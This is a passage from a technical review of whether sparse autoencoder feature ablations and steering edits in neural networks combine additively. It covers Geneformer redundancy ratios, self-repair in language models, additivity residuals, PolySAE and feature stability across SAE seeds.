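Here $d$ is Cohen's $d$, an effect size that divides an average change by a standard deviation. A ratio below 1 is subadditive and one above 1 is superadditive. The average ratio was 0.59 for the seven same-pathway triples and 0.56 for the mixed triple. Of 5,000 measured effects on layer-17 features, 94.1% were subadditive, 5.8% were additive and 7 were superadditive.

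Kendiukhov also reports an earlier test of 20 same-pathway pairs, all subadditive, with a median ratio of 0.74. The design of that test is hard to check. Kendiukhov credits it to a companion study, but the March 2026 version of that study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), lists removing two features at once as unexplored. So does another companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). The pairs inside the eight triples are better documented, and their average ratios were similar, from 0.72 to 0.78.

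A more serious problem is that the ratio can fall below 1 even when effects add exactly. Suppose removing feature A lowers a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, and removing B independently does the same. Each removal has a $d$ of magnitude 1. If the effects add in every cell, removing both lowers the later feature by 2 on average, but the standard deviation also grows to 1.41, so the joint $d$ is 1.41 and the ratio is 0.71. For three such features, the ratio is 0.58. The reported ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 are close to these values.

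This calculation assumes that the standard deviation measures how much the change varies between cells. *Causal Circuit Tracing* describes keeping a running mean and variance of that change, but it also calls the standard deviation "pooled", which could mean something else. Repeating the analysis with average changes that aren't divided by a standard deviation would settle the question.

The absolute values in the ratio create a second bias. If removing A changes a later feature by −3, removing B changes it by +1, and the effects add, then removing both changes it by −2. The ratio is then 2/4 = 0.5, even though the interaction is zero. Effects that add exactly can never give a ratio above 1, so the bias is towards subadditivity.

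Some of the subadditivity may still be real. Because the features in each triple come from different layers, removing an early one can weaken a later one before the second ablation. Kendiukhov found that 80.1% of the significant effects of removing a Geneformer feature were decreases in later features. For example, removing a DNA-repair feature at layer 0 weakened a DNA-damage feature at layer 1. Ablating a feature that has already lost most of its strength has little further effect. Similarly, when two genes act one after the other in a pathway, deleting both has little more effect than deleting one.

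The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects falls from 0.74 for pairs of removed features to 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov concludes from this that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, but pair interactions alone would lower the ratio. If each single effect is 1 and each pair has a joint effect of 1.5, the ratio for each pair is 0.75 and its interaction is −0.5. Adding the three single effects and three pair interactions predicts a joint effect of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for the triple, a ratio of 0.50. The measured ratio of 0.59 is higher, so in this simplified case the third-order interaction slightly offsets the pair interactions.

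### Two opposite meanings of "redundancy"

Kendiukhov uses "redundancy" for subadditive effects, where the second removal adds little to the effect of the first. Researchers who study backup components use the same word for superadditive effects, where the first removal does little because another component takes over. The following example shows the difference for two components that both contribute to a score of 10.

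| Case | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | Joint effect divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlapping effects | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| backup | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |

Someone planning to remove a harmful capability needs to know whether the two components have overlapping effects or one serves as a backup for the other. If their effects overlap, removing either component has most of the effect of removing both. If one is a backup, removing a single component may make it seem irrelevant, because the capability survives until both are gone.

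The mix-up also affects the interpretation of the Geneformer results. Kendiukhov suggests that each feature carries a redundant copy of the pathway's information. If the later layers could use either copy, removing one feature should do little and removing both should do much more, but the ratios indicate the opposite. Kendiukhov also takes the lack of superadditive effects as evidence against AND gates, which need several features at once. But removing the inputs of an AND gate has subadditive effects, as in the threshold circuits described earlier. The results are therefore evidence against backups among these features, but are consistent with AND gates.

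### Self-repair in language models

Backups are well known in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated by contributing more to the correct answer. This happened even in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

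Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. Later components usually restored only part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied considerably between prompts, and on some prompts they overcorrected. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the remaining signal when a head's contribution disappears. Another part came from a few neurons that normally counteract the head's contribution and do so less once the head is removed.

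Self-repair makes a single ablation understate what a component does. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the correct answer, and head B adds nothing while A is working but 1.4 when A is missing. Removing A alone lowers the score by 0.6, removing B alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 2. The interaction is −1.4 because B makes up 1.4 of the loss when only A is removed.

The opposing neurons also produce an interaction, though they aren't backups. Suppose head A adds 2 and a neuron subtracts 1, but only when A is present. The score is 1 with both intact, 0 without A, 2 without the neuron and 0 without either. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. The single effects have opposite signs, so calling the joint effect superadditive or subadditive makes little sense. An experimenter who sees only that the score falls less than expected after removing A can't tell this case from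 a true backup.

A newer test, *Conditional Co-Ablation*, supports the backup explanation for one well-studied group of heads. Removing the eleven name-completion heads described earlier together had nearly twice the effect predicted from removing each one separately. Rescaling accounted for only a small part of the repair.

### How duplicate features can hide an effect

Compensation can come from the same layer as well as from later ones. An SAE may spread one concept over several features at the same place in the model, which is why ablating a single feature rarely worked in *Many Are My Names*.

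The extreme case is a pair of near-duplicates, two features with almost the same decoder direction. Suppose each contributes 2 along that direction, and a later unit turns on when the total exceeds 1.5. If both features are active on the same token, the total is 4. Removing one leaves 2, so the unit stays on and the removed feature seems to have no effect. The unit turns off only if both are removed, which brings the total to 0.

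The effects of removing two duplicates can also add, with no interaction. This happens if the SAE uses one duplicate on some prompts and the other on the rest, because each removal then has its full effect on its own prompts and none on the others. It also happens if the later layers respond linearly, so that removing one duplicate has half the effect of removing both. One duplicate therefore completely masks the removal of the other only when both are active together and one is enough for the later layers.

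Comparing two ablation methods can help detect duplicate features. Projecting out a feature's direction also removes a duplicate, which subtracting only that feature's contribution would leave in place. If projection has a much larger effect, other features probably carry the same signal, though some of the difference may come from unrelated features that partly overlap with that direction.

A typical pair of features in Geneformer's dictionaries can't be near-duplicates, since Kendiukhov reports that the average cosine between two features in a layer is only 0.033 to 0.040 in magnitude. But a dictionary of 4,608 features has more than 10 million pairs, so a few thousand near-duplicate pairs would barely change the average. Finding them would require checking each feature's closest neighbour.

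Features that are active together are also worth checking for interactions. Geneformer's SAEs use 32 of their 4,608 features at a time, so two average, unrelated features would both be active on only about 1 token in 20,000. But the typical feature is active together with at least one feature in a later layer about 100 times as often as chance would predict.

It is less clear that co-activation statistics reveal which features affect each other. Kendiukhov reports that 91 to 95% of the features affected by an ablation were also linked to earlier features by co-activation, and takes this as validation of both methods. But those co-activation links reached 89 to 95% of all features in the layers concerned, so a random selection would have overlapped almost as much. Frequent co-activation is a reason to test a pair of features, but it has not yet been shown to predict the result.

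### Suppressing pairs of SAE features in a language model

The closest thing to a double knockout of SAE features in a language model is a small test by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied three features that are active when Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct answers introspective questions, labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimers", and "wonder about the cosmos". The features aren't duplicates, since the highest cosine similarity between any two is 0.24.

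The researchers suppressed the features by steering, subtracting a vector of length 500 along each feature's direction at every token, where activations had an average length of about 1,600. They then asked the model for a soup recipe, instructions for changing a tyre and an explanation of how a car engine works, none of which should depend on these features.

| Features suppressed | Total length subtracted | Result on the unrelated tasks |
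|---|---|---|
| one | 500 | readable answers |
| two | about 700 to 790 | engine explanation breaks down, most recipes and tyre instructions stay readable |
| all three | about 955 | all three tasks break down |

The pair results may reflect a stronger edit rather than an interaction between particular features, even though the features seem able to stand in for one another. Suppressing more features makes the edit larger, and suppressing each feature alone at twice the strength also ruined the engine explanation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the pair results in words and give no failure rates, so readers can't calculate an interaction from them.

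The test of all three features controlled for size more carefully. In some answers, the model kept the format of a recipe but filled it with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 answers with all three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 answers with steering in random directions that distorted the activations about as much. Suppressing any of five other triples of features that are active on everyday tasks, matched for total length, produced no such answers among 360. The strange codes therefore depend on which features are suppressed.

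General damage follows a different pattern. The other triples made the model repeat words in a loop in 8 to 54% of answers, compared with 4% for the original triple. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone, at a strength that caused similar distortion, produced invented codes in 1 of 90 answers. This rate is lower than the original triple's, but the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few answers.

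A second experiment on Gemma-2-2B-it gave a larger contrast. Strengthening three features together made 58.3% of answers to the unrelated tasks break down, compared with none when one of them was strengthened alone at the same coefficient and 1.7% for random directions of the same total length. This looks superadditive, but the comparison doesn't include the other two features alone, and either of them might have caused much of the damage.

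### How much a few chosen pairs can establish

The DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 pairs show that adding the effects of two separate removals can give a very poor estimate of the effect of removing both, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers chose the rows in these pairs for their extreme activations, and removing most ordinary rows in the same layers had almost no effect. The Geneformer features shared a pathway, and the Qwen features were all active in the same kind of answer. None of these samples represents the pairs that someone might pick for an unrelated purpose.

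The samples are also small. If 20 pairs drawn at random contained no superadditive ones, up to about 14% of all pairs could still be superadditive, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the yeast map, about 2.4% of double mutants had negative interactions, so a geneticist who tested 20 at random would have a 60% chance of finding none and might wrongly conclude that yeast genes have no backups. Larger samples of SAE features, like the one Ma and colleagues used, give better estimates of how common interactions are.

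The studies can't be pooled because the DNABERT-2 study removed rows of weights and measured loss, while the Geneformer study removed SAE features and measured standardised changes in other features. The ratios of 72 and 0.74 might differ because of the models, the components removed or the scores used. One could separate these explanations by removing random pairs of rows and random pairs of features from the same model and recording the same score for both.

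Choosing pairs by their single effects would take less computation but could miss interactions. In DNABERT-2, removing row 264 or row 294 alone changed the loss by about 0.02 or less, so a search that kept only components with large single effects could easily have discarded both.

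## Do sparse autoencoder features compose better than other directions?

SAE features combine more additively than random mixtures of the same features, at least when researchers remove features that are already active. Ma and colleagues tested this in 18 combinations of model and behaviour, using random subsets of features instead of a few chosen pairs. In all 18, an additive model explained more of the behaviour for the features than for the mixtures. But they fitted the additive model to joint edits, and such a model can fit well even when adding up the effects of single edits predicts the joint effect poorly.

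### Removing random subsets of active features

For each prompt, the researchers pick one layer and one token position and find the 16 SAE features most active there. They subtract the contributions of a random subset of the 16 and record a score. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the unedited model. The researchers sample 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets for each prompt, fit a predictive model to 256 of them and test it on the other 128.

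The main experiments use Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, at layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through the network. The six behaviours are copying a name, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun after a biography, recalling a fact, completing a sentence with the right one of two names, and comparing two numbers. Each score is a logit or a difference between two logits, so the interactions can't come from converting logits to probabilities.

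Their measure is the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), the share of the variation in the score that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the best additive model}}{\text{variance of the score over all subsets}}$$

A value of 0.05 means the best additive model explains 95% of the variance. $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is the same quantity for a model that also has a term for every pair. The researchers estimate both from subsets held out for testing.

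In the earlier example, the scores 10, 8, 7 and 2 have a variance of 8.69. The best additive model is off by 0.75 on each score, which gives a mean squared error of 0.56. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is therefore 0.56 / 8.69 = 0.065.

Ma and colleagues prove that the residual consists entirely of interactions when each feature is kept or removed independently with probability one half:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{1}{V}\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bar I_{ij}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{64}\sum_{\text{triples}} \bar I_{ijk}^{\,2} + \cdots\right)$$

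Here $V$ is the variance, and $\bar I_{ij}$ is the interaction between features $i$ and $j$, averaged over every way of keeping or removing the others. In the example, the only interaction is −3, which gives 9/16 = 0.56 in the numerator, as before. The formula adds up the squared coefficients of the Walsh expansion. Because it averages each interaction before squaring it, a pair that interacts positively on half the backgrounds and negatively on the rest may add nothing to the first sum. The variation in that pair's interaction then appears in the terms for triples and larger groups.

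A low residual also limits how badly the additive model can rank different edits. Suppose two subsets have scores that differ by 3, and the model puts them in the wrong order. It predicts a difference of zero or one with the opposite sign, so its error on the difference must be at least 3. Large reversals therefore require large errors. Squaring and averaging over all pairs of subsets gives

$$\text{ordering error} \le \mathrm{SAR}_1$$

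where the ordering error weights each reversal by the squared difference in score and divides by twice the variance. Swapping two nearly equal subsets hardly counts. The reverse doesn't hold. If the true score were a steep but steadily rising curve of an additive sum, that sum could rank every subset correctly while missing many of the scores.

### Small residuals at late layers

Residuals were typically small, with the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ over 1,000 prompts ranging from 0.015 for name completion in Mistral-7B to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama-3.1 8B. In all three language models, recalling facts was less additive than copying a name or making a verb agree. The additive models also ranked the test subsets well. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured scores, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, was 0.9782.

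Adding all 120 pair terms raised rank fidelity to 0.9959 and improved it in all 18 settings. Since the additive models already ranked the subsets well, other measures show better what the pairs contribute. When the researchers used each model to pick the test subset with the highest score, the additive model's choice fell short of the best one by 2.7% of the range of scores on average, and the pairwise model's by 0.5%. The additive model was wrong about whether an edit raised or lowered the score, compared with the unedited model, in about 9% of cases, and the pairwise model in about 5%.

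The pairwise model has 137 coefficients and the additive model has 17, so the pairwise model might have done better just because it is more flexible. To check this, the researchers replaced the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms, and these models ranked the subsets worse in all 18 settings. For agreement, pronouns, facts and name completion, pairs accounted for 63 to 87% of what the additive model left unexplained in each language model, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma-3 4B.

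The residuals are larger for edits made earlier in the network. The researchers measured $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ for copying, fact recall and name completion at several layers of each model. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.28 at the earliest layers they tested, and fell towards the later layers in eight of the nine cases. For copying in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was copying in Llama-3.1 8B, where it fell from 0.200 at layer 8 to 0.045 at layer 21, then rose to 0.256 at layer 27. An edit near the output passes through fewer nonlinear steps, which would explain most of the trend. Edits to early layers should therefore interact more than the main results suggest.

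In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the set from 6 features to 20 raised the median residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. Researchers who want to remove a capability may ablate far more than 20 features, at several layers and on every token. The six behaviours are also simple tasks scored from the next token, so the results may not apply to qualities such as tone or honesty in a long answer. Choosing features by how active they are could also make additivity easier to achieve, because if only three of the 16 affect the score, only three pairs can interact.

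An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't seem to have more predictable edits. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Across prompts, the share of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with the additive model's errors in predicting the direction of an edit's effect. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the same errors, but some of this is built in because both are calculated from the same predictions. The near-zero correlation for reconstruction is more informative, and it makes sense because every edit leaves the unreconstructed part of the activation in place.

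### Rotating the same 16 contributions

These residuals could be small because late layers respond almost linearly to any edit, whether or not it follows SAE features. To test this, Ma and colleagues divided the same total contribution into 16 different pieces. Each new piece is a mixture of the original contributions. For three contributions $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, one permitted set of mixtures is

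$$-\tfrac13 c_1+\tfrac23 c_2+\tfrac23 c_3, \qquad \tfrac23 c_1-\tfrac13 c_2+\tfrac23 c_3, \qquad \tfrac23 c_1+\tfrac23 c_2-\tfrac13 c_3$$

The researchers create the three mixtures by multiplying the features' contributions by a random rotation that leaves their sum unchanged. The mixtures therefore add up to $c_1+c_2+c_3$, and removing all of them has the same effect as removing all three features. They also span the same space as the original contributions, and their squared lengths have the same total. The effects differ only when one or two are removed. The researchers tried eight rotations on each of 100 prompts per setting.

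The table gives the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ for SAE features, followed by the median for rotations.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying a name | 0.041, 0.083 | 0.023, 0.058 | 0.059, 0.166 |
| subject-verb agreement | 0.033, 0.076 | 0.022, 0.120 | 0.019, 0.070 |
| choosing a pronoun | 0.039, 0.081 | 0.024, 0.141 | 0.109, 0.149 |
| recalling a fact | 0.056, 0.094 | 0.055, 0.133 | 0.080, 0.138 |
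| completing with a name | 0.021, 0.024 | 0.016, 0.038 | 0.049, 0.079 |
| comparing numbers | 0.022, 0.032 | 0.065, 0.066 | 0.063, 0.178 |

SAE features have a lower residual than the rotations in all 18 settings. The gap is largest for pronouns and agreement in Mistral-7B, where the rotations leave more than five times as much unexplained (0.1196 against 0.0218 for agreement). The gap nearly disappears for number comparison in the same model, where the features have a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts. The features also have lower residuals at every layer the researchers tested.

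The rotations are also fairly additive. Even in the worst case, an additive model explains 82% of the variance for arbitrary mixtures. The rotations' residuals also fell with depth in eight of nine cases, so the remaining layers account for part of that trend. Much of the additivity would therefore appear with almost any way of dividing up the activation, and the SAE increases it further.

Part of that improvement may come from how unevenly the features contribute. Suppose a later layer squares the total along some direction, and one feature contributes 2 to that total while the others contribute nothing. The score is 4 with the feature and 0 without it, which an additive model reproduces exactly. If the signal is instead split into two pieces that each contribute 1, the score is 4 with both, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, which is an interaction of +2. The layer is equally nonlinear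 in both cases, but it creates an interaction only when the signal is spread over several pieces, as it is after a rotation. An SAE that gathers a concept into one feature can therefore have a low residual even if the later layers are strongly nonlinear. This is useful for editing, but it doesn't imply that two features which both matter will have additive effects. Comparing the features with mixtures whose effects are equally uneven would show how much of the improvement comes from unevenness.

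The effects of removing different parts of a single feature's contribution also don't always add. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each feature's contribution into a part along the activations' dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it, and removes the parts separately or together. For the 50 most influential features in Llama-3.1-8B, each tested alone, removing the parts separately raised the loss by a total of 0.727, while removing them together raised it by 0.825, so the effects were superadditive in total. In Pythia-6.9B, the effects were subadditive in total, at 2.231 for separate removal and 1.992 for joint removal.

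### Why a low residual does not mean that single effects sum

Ma and colleagues first ask whether summing features' known individual effects predicts their joint effect. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ does not test this, because it uses the coefficients that fit best over all subsets. A random subset leaves out about eight of the 16 features, so each coefficient describes a feature's average effect in a model that is already missing seven or eight others. With 384 subsets drawn from 65,536 for each prompt, a subset with only one feature removed should appear in only about one prompt in eleven.

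Suppose, as an invented example, that removing any one of 16 features lowers a score by 1, and that each pair removed together lowers it by a further 0.2. The table compares the resulting change from the unedited score with the two predictions, to show how far the predictions can differ.

| Features removed | True change | Sum of single effects | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
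| 1 | −1 | −1 | +3.5 |
| 8 | −13.6 | −8 | −14 |
| 16 | −40 | −16 | −34 |

Most random subsets leave out between 5 and 11 of the 16 features, and the best additive model is very accurate in that range. Its residual is 0.012, lower than any median in the main experiments. But removing all 16 features has 2.5 times the effect predicted by adding up the effects of removing each one alone. Over all subsets, this sum of single effects has an $R^2$ of −0.79, so it is less accurate than guessing the average. The best additive model is off by 6 near the unedited model, and it overstates the effect of removing one feature by a factor of 2.5.

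The ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2 showed a gap of this kind. The size of the gap for SAE features is unknown because Ma and colleagues report prediction errors only for fitted models. They could measure it by adding 16 single-feature removals to the 384 runs for each prompt. Until then, the low residuals suggest only that someone who has measured several hundred joint edits on a prompt can usually summarise them with one number per feature. They don't support the common practice of measuring each feature alone and adding the results.

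### Steering with 16 published features

Additive predictions did much worse when Ma and colleagues added directions instead of removing active features. They took 16 steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), each in a different layer between 12 and 30. *CorrSteer* selects one SAE feature per layer whose strength while the model writes an answer correlates with the answer being correct. It sets the steering strength to the feature's average strength on correct answers.

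The researchers tested 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. They fitted the predictive models to half of those combinations and tested the models on the other half.

| | Removing active features | Adding steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| features | the 16 most active on each prompt | the same 16 on every question |
| where | one layer and token | 16 layers |
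| score | logits on one prompt | accuracy over 1,400 questions |
| residual, additive model | 0.015 to 0.082 | 0.6424 |
| rank fidelity, additive model | 0.9782 | 0.5874 |
| rank fidelity with pairs | 0.9959 | 0.7790 |

Pair terms lowered the steering residual to 0.3891 and more than halved the ordering error, from 0.1444 to 0.0606. They helped in ten of the 14 subjects. In chemistry, they raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71, but in law they lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, and a pairwise model fitted to 512 combinations can easily overfit to a few unusual answers.

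The table suggests several reasons for the difference between removal and steering. One is the choice of score, because a model's accuracy changes only when its top answer changes. If the correct option trails by 3 logits and each of two directions raises it by 2, neither direction alone changes the answer, but both together do. The effects on accuracy are then superadditive even though the effects on the logits add exactly.

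How edits interact also depends on how many layers they span. With directions at 16 layers, the effects of earlier edits pass through the later edited layers, whereas contributions removed at a single layer all enter the next layer at once. Steering can also push the activation beyond its usual range, while removal only takes away what is already there. Zhou (2026) argues in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* that, in an idealised random dictionary, adding enough directions must eventually activate unintended features.

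A high residual can also result from weak single effects, because $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is a share of the variance. If most directions hardly change the accuracy on average, even small interactions will make up most of the variation. Cho and colleagues' pruning step keeps only the features that improve accuracy on validation questions. In Llama-3.1 8B, it kept 24 of 31 layers for an easier exam but only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, so most of the 16 directions probably do little for accuracy on their own. In the smaller Gemma-2 2B, steering one feature in every layer raised MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 30.4% to 30.9%. Ma and colleagues don't give the spread of accuracies over the 1,024 combinations, which makes it hard to tell whether these interactions are large in absolute terms or only relative to tiny single effects.

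The estimate also depends on how many combinations the researchers measured. For the same 16 directions, the additive model's residual was 0.64 with 1,024 combinations and 0.78 with 384. With 6 directions, it was 0.26.

These two experiments do not show that steering is inherently less additive than ablation, because they differ in edit strength, layers and scores. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) finds that comparisons between edits can change with how their strength is set. A fairer test would remove and add the same features at one layer, with changes of equal length, and record the same logits. The steering result does show that low residuals for removal do not guarantee that steering across many layers will be close to additive when judged by accuracy.

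### Choosing directions by how later layers use them

Standard SAE training ignores the later layers, so directions chosen another way might combine more predictably. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find such directions, choosing ones with as few connections as possible between adjacent layers.

The method first discards directions in which the activations hardly vary and rescales the others to equal variance. It then uses gradients over many inputs to calculate how strongly each direction affects each feature in the next layer. Finally, it rotates the activations to line up with the main patterns in those gradients and drops directions that have no effect. The resulting features are ordered by their influence on the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks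 directions only by how much the activations vary along them.

The measure of success was how many connections between features could be cut without harming the network. In a small image classifier, the new directions always needed fewer connections than PCA directions, and a single new direction at each layer isolated the difference between animals and vehicles. In a transformer trained to do modular addition, the new directions needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five training runs, but across the feed-forward layer in only three.

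The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could cut 80 to 95% of the connections with either set of directions before the loss rose by 0.1. The new directions had a slight and noisy advantage, but they were hard to interpret, apart from a few that tracked a token's position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method wrongly assumes language models have at most one feature per dimension, whereas superposition would require many more features than dimensions.

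Even if the method had fully succeeded, it wouldn't have guaranteed that the effects of edits add. In this method, an "interaction" is the influence of one feature on another in the next layer, which geneticists would not call epistasis. An AND gate with two inputs and one output has only two connections, yet the effects of its inputs are far from additive. With fewer connections, two edits would have fewer ways to affect the same feature, but when they did, their effects might still not add.

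### Adding pair and triple terms to the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the large dictionary but change how the features rebuild the activation. Their example is the word "Starbucks". A standard SAE can represent it with a dedicated feature, or with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but in the second case it can't distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions stars and coffee. PolySAE adds a vector that contributes only when both features are active:

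$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i + \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, v_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} f_i f_j f_k\, v_{ijk}$$

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own vector. PolySAE instead compresses the feature strengths into a few dozen shared numbers, squares and cubes them, and maps the results back to the activation. For GPT-2 small, this makes the SAE only about 3% larger.

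The pair and triple terms didn't make the reconstruction more accurate. Across 12 combinations of language model and SAE type, PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the standard SAE's in seven, lower in three and the same in two, though the differences were small. If missing pair terms were a major source of reconstruction error, adding them should have reduced it. But when Koromilas and colleagues used the single best feature to classify texts, for example by topic or language, PolySAE's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was about 8 points higher than the standard SAE's. The gain was around 11 points in GPT-2 small for one type of SAE, but less than 1 point in Gemma-2-2B for the same type.

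The strength of PolySAE's pair terms had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often two features were active together, so the terms don't simply reflect co-occurrence. For the ordinary covariance between SAE features, the correlation was 0.82. A language model rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well they matched the combined meaning of their two features, and 12% scored above 0.9.

Koromilas and colleagues also tested steering on 27 combined concepts in GPT-2 small. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", for instance, made the model output the name of the Keystone XL pipeline, while the matching directions from a standard SAE gave the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE raised the rank of the intended word in the model's predictions for all 27 concepts, and did better than the standard SAE for 21. The researchers added only the two single-feature directions, $v_i + v_j$,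 without the pair vector $v_{ij}$, so the test suggests that training with pair terms gives better single directions, but doesn't show that the pair vectors have the intended effect on behaviour. It also can't reveal an interaction, because the researchers didn't steer with each direction alone.

Pair terms in the decoder may even make edits less additive. With a standard SAE, two ablations at the same layer at least add exactly in the activation. With PolySAE, removing either "star" or "coffee" removes that feature's own vector and the Starbucks vector. Removing both features together subtracts the Starbucks vector only once, while the sum of the separate changes would subtract it twice. The edits therefore interact in the activation itself, before any later layer has processed them.

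That need not be a disadvantage, since the decoder gives the size of this interaction in advance. If later layers process the Starbucks part of the activation as a unit, an additive model with a third term for that part might predict behaviour better than one with only the two features. Ma and colleagues did not test a polynomial dictionary, so it is still unknown whether PolySAE lowers the residual.

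### Ablations across training runs

A table of effects and interactions is useful only for the dictionary it describes, because two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random values.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

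Removing a set of stable features from the reconstruction also increased the loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for how rarely unstable features are active. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. Together, they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different SAEs often divide the same region along different directions.

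The rotation experiment shows that dividing the same activation in different ways can change the interactions between features that are edited together. Two SAEs might give the same total contribution for a group of features but different interacting pairs.

Comparing directions is only a partial test, since two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what their ablations do. The study used DINOv2 and SigLIP, transformers that turn an image into vectors. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and paired the features of each two SAEs one to one, so that the paired directions matched as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated a feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the network's output:

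$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change from ablating the original feature, $\delta'$ is the change from ablating its partner, and the sums run over 500 images. The ablation counts as carrying over if the error is at most 0.25, which means $\delta$ and $\delta'$ differ by at most half the size of $\delta$.

| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs whose ablation carries over | Features that carry over to all four other SAEs |
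|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

These rates are well above chance. None of 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. The large differences between settings are harder to explain, because the layer, the network and the dictionary size all vary. The SAEs with the fewest active features gave the best result. A typical SAE for a language model is sparser still, but the 70% figure may not apply there.

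In all three settings, every pair of features that passed had a cosine similarity above 0.7 both between their output directions and between the directions that activate them. But this similarity was not sufficient, since 208 of the 512 pairs that met both thresholds at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

Li also tried replacing a feature with several features from the other SAE, in case the second SAE had split it up. Even a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features rarely helped. At most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs in each setting passed. This makes the shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found less reassuring. Two dictionaries can cover the same region and still offer no equivalent edit, because each feature's strength varies differently from token to token. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two studies used different kinds of network.

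A simpler test compares what the two features contribute at the edited layer. It takes less computation because it doesn't run the rest of the network, and it wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At least one of these mistakes seems to come from the later layers. Two features had nearly the same contributions (an error of 0.18), but ablating them had clearly different effects on the output (0.45), and the difference persisted on new images.

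Li tested only single ablations. A joint edit needs usable partners for both features, and if features carried over independently, both would have them in only about 1%, 17% and 49% of cases in the three settings. Even when both do, the interaction might not carry over, because the effect of each ablation may differ from its partner's by up to half its size, and many interactions between SAE features are smaller than that. Anyone who publishes a measured interaction between two features should therefore also publish the SAE, and ideally repeat the measurement with an SAE trained from another seed.

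## Do several steering vectors keep their effects when applied at once?

Two steering vectors of moderate strength can keep nearly all of their separate effects. When experimenters make each vector as strong as they can without degrading the model's output, the vectors usually have weaker effects together than alone. Published results look contradictory partly because researchers test two different things. A few check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. Most check only whether the model still shows both target behaviours, a test the model can fail even when the effects add.

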